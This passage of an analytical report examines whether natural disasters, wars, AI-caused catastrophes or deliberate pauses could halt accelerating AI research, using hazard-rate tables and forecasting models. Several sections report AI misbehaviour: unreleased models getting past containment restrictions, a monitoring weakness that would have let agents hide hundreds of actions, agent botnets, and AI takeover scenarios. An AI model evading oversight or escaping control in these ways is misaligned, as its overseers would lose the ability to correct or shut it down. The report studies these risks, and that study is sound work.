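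Many disasters would not stop research, however. If a type of disaster has a hazard rate of 4% a year, and one in four such disasters would stop research for years, the hazard rate for a stop is 1% a year. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 55%, but the chance of one that stops research is 18%.

The table shows how likely the events themselves are. The first three rows are based on historical records, and the last two are based on forecasts from 2021–2023, converted into a constant yearly rate.

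| Event | Chance in one year | In five years | In twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Eruption with a larger effect on climate than Tambora in 1815 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Solar storm nearly as strong as that of 1859 | 0.3–2% | 1.5–10% | 6–34% |
| Great-power war | 1–3% | 5–14% | 18–45% |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 3–5% | 14–22% | 45–63% |

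### Pandemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's severity as the share of the world's population it killed per year. The mix of mild and severe epidemics stayed much the same over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so the risk of a severe one rose and fell with it.

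The influenza of 1918–1920 killed about 5.7 in every thousand people per year. At the recent rate of new epidemics, an epidemic that intense happens about once in 400 years (95% confidence interval 332 to 489). Around 1918 the average gap was 91 years. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge. The gap would then shrink to 127 years, and the chance of such an epidemic within twenty years would rise from 5% to 15%. An epidemic as intense as COVID-19 happens about once in 59 years.

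These estimates leave out engineered diseases, as well as epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, one group's median forecast was a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050, and the same chance for a natural pandemic.

Even a severe pandemic might delay research only briefly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work by 2043. They put the chance of another pandemic like 1918's at 18%, but the chance that a natural pandemic would delay such AI past 2043 at only 5%. This implies that a little over a quarter of pandemics like 1918's would delay it that long.

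Their 18% figure is based on Marani and colleagues' work but uses the higher future rate, rounded up to 1% a year. At today's rate, the chance of such a pandemic over twenty years is about 5%, and by the same reasoning, the chance of a long delay would be 1.4%.

### Eruptions and solar storms

Large eruptions are more common than geologists used to think. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial*, used sulphur in ice from Greenland and Antarctica to count eruptions over about 43,000 years. They found 69 with a larger effect on climate than Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815. That is 1.6 per thousand years, about five times the rate in the geological record for eruptions of Tambora's class. Geologists miss many old eruptions, but they also measure size differently, by the volume of magma rather than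 by sulphur.

The eruption of Tambora killed an estimated 100,000 people locally. According to the University of Cambridge, average global temperatures fell by a degree, and crop failures led to famine, uprisings and epidemics. The volcano expert Mike Cassidy and the risk researcher Lara Mani put the chance of another eruption of that class in the next hundred years at one in six. They expect it to cost trillions of dollars, on a similar scale to the COVID-19 pandemic. A loss of that size would probably delay research but not stop it for years, unless the food shortages also caused wars or brought down governments. Eruptions as powerful as Taupo's in New Zealand, 25,000 years ago, could do far more damage, but Lin and colleagues found only three of them, about one every 14,000 years.

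Solar storms are a more direct threat to computing because they can disrupt power grids. Scientists measure a storm by how much it weakens the Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). *Extreme solar events* (Cliver et al., 2022) gives roughly −900 to −1,000 nT for the three strongest storms with magnetic records, in 1859, 1872 and 1921. It compares estimates of how often a storm of −850 nT or stronger occurs, which range from once every 49 years to once every 333 years, with several close to once a century.

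Estimates of the chance of another storm like the 1859 Carrington event differ just as much. *Solar extreme events* (2015) cites one estimate of 12% per decade and another of 3%, while *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites 4–6%. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) estimates only one in about 500 years, or 2% per decade. The estimates differ partly because the strength of the 1859 storm is disputed. Yermolaev and colleagues assumed a strength of −1,760 nT, nearly twice the recent estimate of −949 nT, and stronger storms are rarer.

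It is less clear how much harm such a storm would do. The storm of March 1989 reached −589 nT and blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A storm like the one in 1859 could cut power over a much larger area. Engineers disagree about whether it would mostly trip safety equipment, in which case power would return within days, or destroy many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Only the loss of many transformers would be likely to stop research for long.

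Natural disasters are very unlikely to stop research by causing human extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million. The true yearly chance is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

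In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, the strict limit rises by only about a fifth when they correct for the fact that nobody would be alive to do the calculation if humanity had died out.

This result has limited relevance to research, partly because it doesn't cover nuclear war or other dangers that people create. Also, the loss of a few chip factories would be enough to hold back AI research, whereas extinction, as *Extinction of the human species* explains, would require a disaster that killed almost everyone in every environment where people live.

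### War between major powers

Two world wars have begun since 1900, a rate of about 1.6 per century, but none has begun since 1945. If the risk had stayed constant at 1.6% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would still have been 28%. The long gap is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

The forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected vary widely. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043, or about 3% a year, and a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050, or about 1% a year. The two questions differ, since a great-power war could involve only two countries.

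Forecasts of war over Taiwan were higher. In July 2021, the median of six forecasters with strong records gave a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. No such conflict happened in that period, which is consistent with a 14% forecast. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2035. All of these forecasts are several years old. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also gave little weight to the Metaculus forecasts of world war because users had no money at stake.

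Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, including an allowance for AI progress making war more likely. They estimated that three in four such wars would delay transformative AI past their deadline, mostly because they expected an invasion of Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

### What earlier shocks did to research

A shock can delay research, redirect it to other problems or stop it. COVID-19 mostly delayed and redirected it. The economist Kyle Myers and his colleagues surveyed scientists in the United States and Europe in April 2020 and found that they were working about 54 hours a week, down from 61 before the pandemic. Laboratory scientists lost much more research time than mathematicians and computer scientists. By January 2021 working hours had largely recovered, but scientists who didn't study COVID-19 had started about a third fewer new projects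 in 2020 than in 2019. That could mean fewer results for several years, even after laboratories reopen.

Meanwhile, the pandemic greatly sped up vaccine development, partly because governments paid for large trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

The First World War did longer-lasting damage by cutting scientists off from one another. Enemy countries stopped exchanging research, and Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years afterwards. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who depended on the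 top 1% of research as among those who depended on the top 3%.

In the Second World War, governments redirected science to military needs. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and produced a working atomic bomb in three years. American penicillin production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Both efforts turned existing discoveries into products, since Alexander Fleming had found penicillin in 1928 and chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The scientists had to set aside other work, so rapid progress on a few urgent problems doesn't show that science as a whole sped up.

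In a war, governments might take over data centres and direct AI companies towards weapons, code-breaking or logistics. If they also wanted better AI for these purposes, they might spend more on AI research than investors would in peacetime. Medicine and other civilian science could slow down at the same time.

None of these shocks stopped research worldwide. But twentieth-century science was spread across thousands of universities and companies, and most of it used equipment that many countries could make. AI research depends on equipment made in far fewer places.

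### Chips, electricity and the people who maintain them

Even fully automated AI research would need chips, electricity and people to look after both, at least until robots could do the work. Chips are especially vulnerable because so few factories can make them. Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced chip production in 2019. In 2023, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the leading AI chips. TSMC has since begun making some of them in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan.

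Earthquakes have done Taiwan's chip factories little lasting harm. After the island's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its chipmaking equipment was working again within ten hours. War is a much greater danger. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said nobody could run the factories after taking them by force, because they need constant contact with suppliers of materials, parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that even a quick, bloodless invasion would stop most production. Employees could refuse to work or sabotage the equipment, suppliers could disable it remotely, and sanctions could cut off parts and gases.

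Other factories could not quickly replace the lost production. They would have no spare capacity, engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a different manufacturing process, and new factories take years to build.

But AI companies would keep the chips they already had. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, a company would still have 59% after five years. The effect on research would therefore depend on when the invasion happened. If it came before full automation, losing the growth in computing power could halve the pace of AI progress, or slow it even more if experiments also ran short of chips.

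After full automation, better software could keep progress going on a nearly fixed stock of hardware, as in Forethought's simulation. So an invasion that would have delayed automation by years might not stop an acceleration that had already begun. It could still prevent the growth in chip production that might otherwise follow a software plateau.

Long power cuts would hurt automated research more than human research. Without electricity, scientists can still read, think and write, though few can run experiments, whereas an AI researcher stops completely. Most data centres have generators, but these need fuel deliveries to run for more than a few days. A company with data centres on several continents could continue more slowly if one grid failed. Spreading out data centres gives less protection against a solar storm because, as Cliver and colleagues note, the strongest storms cause rapid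 magnetic changes over areas where much of the world's population lives.

A pandemic would probably hurt automated research less than research done by people, because AI systems don't fall ill, care for relatives or lose access to their offices. But technicians would still have to replace failed chips, operate power stations and run chip factories. There are fewer of these technicians than scientists, but some would be harder to replace at short notice. COVID-19 was far milder than the 1918 influenza, yet it disrupted chip supply chains for years.

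Automation would also make research less dependent on particular people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that losing the thousands of AI experts who live around San Francisco and London to death, conscription or evacuation could set AI back by years. Once AI systems can do these experts' work, a company can store copies of those systems in several countries. Any surviving copy would preserve the skills, although it would be useless without enough chips to run it.

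Research in the physical world would get much less of this protection. A locked-down hospital can't enrol patients in a trial, even if AI systems are ready to analyse the results. Mathematics research could continue wherever there was power and computing equipment.

### Multiplying the chances

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined disasters with technical obstacles in a single calculation. They listed ten conditions for what they call transformative AGI, meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all valuable human work for no more than it costs to pay people, which they put at $25 an hour. For each condition they estimated the chance that it would be met if the earlier ones were, and then multiplied the ten numbers. They did the same for 2100:

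| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
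| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All conditions together | 0.4% | 41% |

They assumed a 10% chance of a depression within twenty years and guessed that half of depressions would cause a long enough delay. Their example is the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by more than 40% and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s.

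Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is low mainly because of the five technical conditions. Even if nothing could derail progress, they would put the chance at only about 1.1%, the product of the probabilities they assign to those conditions. They estimate a 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment, which reduces the 1.1% to 0.4%.

### Objections to the calculation

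Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying many uncertain probabilities almost always gives a small result. They mention a famous failure of the method from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%.

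One critic objected that the calculation makes success depend on too many conditions, when a surplus in one area can make up for a shortage in another. For example, very efficient software reduces the need for cheap chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

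Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for such connections by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met. For instance, they raised their estimates of the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics for a world close to transformative AGI, and assumed that such a world would build factories much faster. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if these adjustments are right, but nobody can check them against past cases.

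Overlap between disasters could cause only a fairly small error in the final estimate. Wars can cause depressions and spread disease, so several derailments may happen together. If the five kinds of derailment overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding all of them would rise from 38% to 70%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%.

The technical conditions are more open to dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure Forethought uses. The critic argued that an estimate this high would imply that existing vision software is vastly more efficient than the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they don't think AI has to imitate neurons precisely, and that their range includes AI needing 10,000 times less computation than the brain, or even less. But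 their 16% chance of low enough running costs depends heavily on where they centre that range.

A more important problem for judging whether research would stop is that "derailment" includes any delay past 2043. A war that postponed transformative AGI from 2042 to 2045 would count as derailment. This is why the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% by 2043 to 72% by 2100, even though the later date leaves 57 more years for disasters. With that much time, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI development to recover even from an interruption lasting decades.

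The deadline also affects how likely a disaster is to come first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI would most likely arrive near the end of the twenty years. They say that anyone who expects it within five or ten years may want to use substantially lower estimates of the derailment risks. Full automation of AI research could come sooner than transformative AGI, because it doesn't need cheap robots or AI that can do every other job.

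The hazard formula can convert their figures to shorter periods. Their estimates for war, pandemics and depressions together imply a 40% chance of at least one long delay over about twenty years, or a hazard rate of 2.6% a year. At that rate, the chance is 12% over five years and less than 4% over the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example of an acceleration. War accounts for about 70% of the rate, so the result depends mainly on forecasts about Taiwan that are now more than three years old.

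## Could faster research cause its own halt?

A fast acceleration leaves less time for a war or a solar storm to interrupt it. But it could also create new dangers, or worry people enough that they stop it. Whether speed raises or lowers the risk of an interruption depends on how the danger builds up.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it adds up for as long as the situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation, such as by using a powerful technology for the first time.

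Suppose people need 30 years of progress at the old pace to develop technology that protects them from disasters. Until they do, there is a 1% chance each calendar year that an outside disaster stops research. New technology itself adds a 0.3% chance of disaster for each year's worth of progress at the old pace.

| Research speedup | Time needed | State risk | Step risk if speed makes no difference | Step risk if each step gets more dangerous with speed |
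|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 30 years | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| 3x | 10 years | 10% | 9% | 24% |
| 10x | 3 years | 3% | 9% | 59% |

The last column assumes that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed, because people have less time to test each new technology and prepare for it. A 10x speedup then raises the combined risk from 32% to 61%. If speed doesn't affect the danger of each step, the same speedup lowers the combined risk to 11%.

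### When acceleration lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built an economic model of this trade-off. They study existential catastrophes, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner define as events that kill everyone or permanently reduce welfare worldwide to zero. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology:

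total hazard = sum over all technology levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress lowers the total risk by reducing the years spent at each level. It can still raise the risk in the next few years, because the dangerous levels arrive sooner.

Acceleration can also lower risk by making people richer. An extra dollar matters less to rich people than to poor ones, so rich people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise with wealth at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

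Step risks complicate this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the key condition from a later version of the paper, which concerns how the hazard rate responds to the rate of experimentation. A simple formula shows why it matters:

hazard rate from new technology = k × speed^n

total hazard from new technology = k × years' worth of progress × speed^(n − 1)

Here k is the hazard rate at the old pace. If n is 1, research ten times as fast is ten times as dangerous per year but takes a tenth of the time, so the total risk from the research stays the same. If n is above 1, faster research raises that total. The last column of the table uses n = 2, and with those numbers the safest speed is about 1.8x.

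The safest speed is above zero whenever staying at a given level of technology carries some risk (state risk), because a society that stays there forever will eventually suffer the disaster. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest growth rate "may easily be high".

Nobody has measured n for AI research. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early version of the paper compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, an image Bostrom uses. In this picture, faster growth means drawing the balls sooner but doesn't change the chance that one of them is a disaster, so n would be 1. The same reader raised an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra computing power and from many people working in parallel. If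 he is right, acceleration makes each step more dangerous.

Two other conditions matter for AI. First, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result in the 2024 paper applies to an acceleration that speeds up all fields equally. AI could instead speed up computer-based work, including weapons design, long before it speeds up clinical trials of vaccines. Second, there has to be a safer period that faster growth would reach sooner. Where *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that nobody reduces the risk from AI, the extinction hazard keeps rising as AI makes the economy larger, so faster growth only brings the danger sooner.

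*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Delaying it leaves more time to make it safe, but also leaves people facing other risks for longer without its help. A delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the other risks combined.

These models don't directly predict when research would stop. An invasion of Taiwan could hold back AI research for years without threatening humanity's survival, and AI systems that had taken over the world might continue the research themselves.

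### Disasters that AI progress could cause

An engineered pandemic could be far deadlier than a natural one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some viruses worked in the laboratory. Causing a pandemic would still be much harder, since an attacker would need laboratory skills and equipment to make a dangerous human virus.

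A severe enough pandemic would stop AI research if it struck before full automation. Once research was fully automated, AI systems could continue it for a while without people, so a pandemic that killed most people could end human direction of the research before it stopped the research itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of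 AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the US government doesn't consider the recent cryptography discoveries an immediate and widespread threat.

A large cyberattack could interrupt AI research for days or weeks by disrupting networks and data centres, but the chips and stored copies of the models would mostly survive. A stop of several years would require physical damage, for example to power grids, or a government order to shut AI systems down. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences.

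Losing control of AI systems would mean being unable to correct them or switch them off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a weakness that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Their finding is evidence about how well a company can supervise its AI, but only weak evidence about whether the AI would try to take over.

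This kind of disaster would probably end human direction of research but not the research itself, because better software and more chips would be useful to AI systems with almost any goal. Until robots could maintain power stations and chip factories, the systems would also have a reason to keep alive the people who do. The systems might still stop improving AI, because a more capable successor might not share their goals.

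A rival state could also attack because it feared losing the race. A technological lead matters more when research is faster. At 2x, a six-month lead equals one year of progress at the old pace, and at 10x it equals five years. A government that expects to fall that far behind has a reason to sabotage its rival's data centres before that happens, even at the risk of war. It might also fear that its rival will lose control of the technology.

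Most of the evidence for this route is of rivalry. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that in November the United States tightened its rules on data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could help prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

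Sabotage of a few data centres would set back one country's research. A war over Taiwan would do wider damage, but research could continue on existing chips, perhaps under military direction.

Speed affects these dangers differently. Once a model that can help make weapons is freely available, the risk lasts until defences improve. This makes it a state risk, and faster defensive research could shorten it. Loss of control is closer to a step risk, because each more capable system brings a new chance that people will fail to supervise it. An arms race may be the clearest case where n is above 1, since faster progress makes the lead more valuable and leaves less time to negotiate.

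### The pauses of 2026

Companies have already stopped some of their AI research on purpose:

| Company | Start | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | About 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

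OpenAI paused training twice, each time after unreleased models had got past the restrictions meant to contain them. Heath (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* and said the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The second pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions and fixed flaws that its own agents had found.

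Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. It moved the start of the training run from November to January and says it will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

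None of these pauses stopped all AI research at either company, and outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its filing for the share sale disclosed a delay of more than a month, weeks before Amodei announced it as a safety measure. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

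Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training a new leading model, it won't use the model to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. If training takes three months and each model helps to build the next, the wait adds about 15% to the time between generations. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models keep working during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. If AI went through six more generations after self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would add only 84 days.

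Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would matter most if AI greatly shortened the rest of the process. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit companies to four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to 26, as long as each new model had to help build the next.

### Calls to slow down, and the government's answer

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate pause.

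On 12 September, Amodei made a stronger appeal for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This acceleration was one of his reasons for slowing down. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more capable ones.

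According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a recent paper by Bostrom concludes that people alive today would often benefit most if developers moved fairly quickly to human-level AI, then paused briefly to study it before using it widely. The paper leaves out the interests of future generations, which might justify a longer delay.

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump sees AI as a contest with China. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition between American companies and the desire for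 profit as further obstacles to a slowdown.

The government hasn't changed its position since October. On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his administration opposes "any form of robust regulation". On 3 December, White House officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of the announced deadlines limits how fast the companies can improve their models.

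Meanwhile, the companies have become more specific about what they want. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed the mandatory waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with risk assessments and independent audits. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford to comply with the rules and small ones could not.

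On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which would limit how fast AI improves, these thresholds would cap its intelligence until developers had shown that their safeguards were good enough. A strict threshold could stop a very fast acceleration after a few months.

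### How long could a halt last?

The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop its most advanced training for weeks while its rivals continue, but they give little reason to expect a company to stop alone for a year. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Amodei calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

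A company that stops alone also loses more ground when research is faster. At 2x, a company that pauses for six weeks loses 12 weeks of progress at the old pace. At 10x, it loses 60 weeks, and a rival that keeps going gains that much ground. Companies may therefore find it hardest to stop when the acceleration is most dangerous, unless their rivals have to stop too.

Employees could press the companies to halt the research. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. They have some leverage until the research is fully automated, because the companies still need them to do it.

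A serious accident could also change the government's position. Garekar considers major safety legislation unlikely before one happens. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan also shut down its undamaged reactors, and for almost two years it ran none. A similar reaction to an AI disaster could stop research for much longer than the damage itself would, though only in the countries that imposed a shutdown.

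A long halt might not prevent a later acceleration. If factories kept making chips while training was on hold, companies would restart with much more computing power, and progress could jump. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists this hardware overhang as one way a delay could increase the risk from AI. A halt that also limited chip production would avoid this problem, but it would need the cooperation of every country that can make advanced chips.

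## What do forecasters expect, and how do the risks combine?

Many forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, but far fewer have estimated how fast research would go afterwards or how long the acceleration would last. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Model, which a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland released in December 2025 to replace their AI 2027 forecast.

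### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a leading AI company as it passes three milestones. The first is an automated coder, which the company has once it would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third is superintelligence, which surpasses the best people at virtually every intellectual task by twice as much as those people surpass the median professional.

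In simplified form, the model calculates progress in three steps:

experiment output = a combination of coding labour and experiment compute

research effort = research taste × experiment output

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(−β)

As software improves, AI does more of the coding and has better research taste, which increases research effort. The exponent β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

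Coding labour and compute combine through the same kind of formula that Davidson used for thinking and compute, with a middle estimate of −0.155 for ρ, so extra coding labour can again speed up research only up to a cap. The modellers' 90% range for this cap, the pace of research with unlimited coding labour, is 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace. The table shows what different caps would mean if research taste and compute stayed the same. "Coding" here means the coding labour that remains after the model's allowance for duplicated work.

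| Pace with unlimited coding | Weight on compute | Pace with 30 times as much coding | Pace with 1,000 times as much coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.90 | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 20x | 0.63 | 2.9x | 6.1x |
| 201x | 0.44 | 5.4x | 19x |

In the bottom row, a thousandfold increase in coding labour speeds up research well past 10x before AI gets any better at choosing experiments. In the top row, more coding labour can at most double the pace. Even if AI also chose experiments as well as the best human researcher, who is 3.7 times as good as the median one in the model, research would go only about seven times as fast. The speedup would then probably plateau, unless AI became far better than humans at choosing experiments. Moving the limit on the speedup from coding labour alone towards the bottom of its range can stretch the time from automated coding to superintelligence to more than six and a half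 years. That limit is a guess, because no company has ever had unlimited coding labour.

Whether the acceleration sustains itself without more compute depends mainly on research taste, or how well AI chooses experiments. With Lifland's middle values, each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's choice of experiments about 19% more valuable, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by about 20%. The pace therefore falls by about 5% with each doubling, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas in 38% of the simulations, whereas Davidson and Houlden's figures implied about a 60% chance of acceleration.

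The two models differ partly in how they account for improvements in AI's research ability. Davidson and Houlden convert a more capable AI researcher into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Model uses the speed at which AI has passed through the human range on other skills to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves. Neither method measures research taste directly, and experiments to measure it have barely begun.

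A fading loop can still lead to superintelligence, because the model lets the company keep adding chips. Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast because the model leaves out AI-designed hardware and the possibility that AI researchers switch to work that needs less compute. Getting there within a year roughly matches the pace of AI 2027's middle estimates, which Forethought converted to an average speedup of about 9x. If it takes three years, there might not be any year at 10x.

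### What changed in 2026

The original model used METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added other methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that automated coding would arrive at 20x. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so automated coding would arrive in May 2028.

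Kokotajlo's overall median for automated coding was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The update also required the simulated company to train a new model before benefiting from better software, which lowered the chance of a very fast route to superintelligence.

METR's assessment of Anthropic undermined these forecasts less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling if speedups multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless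 there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

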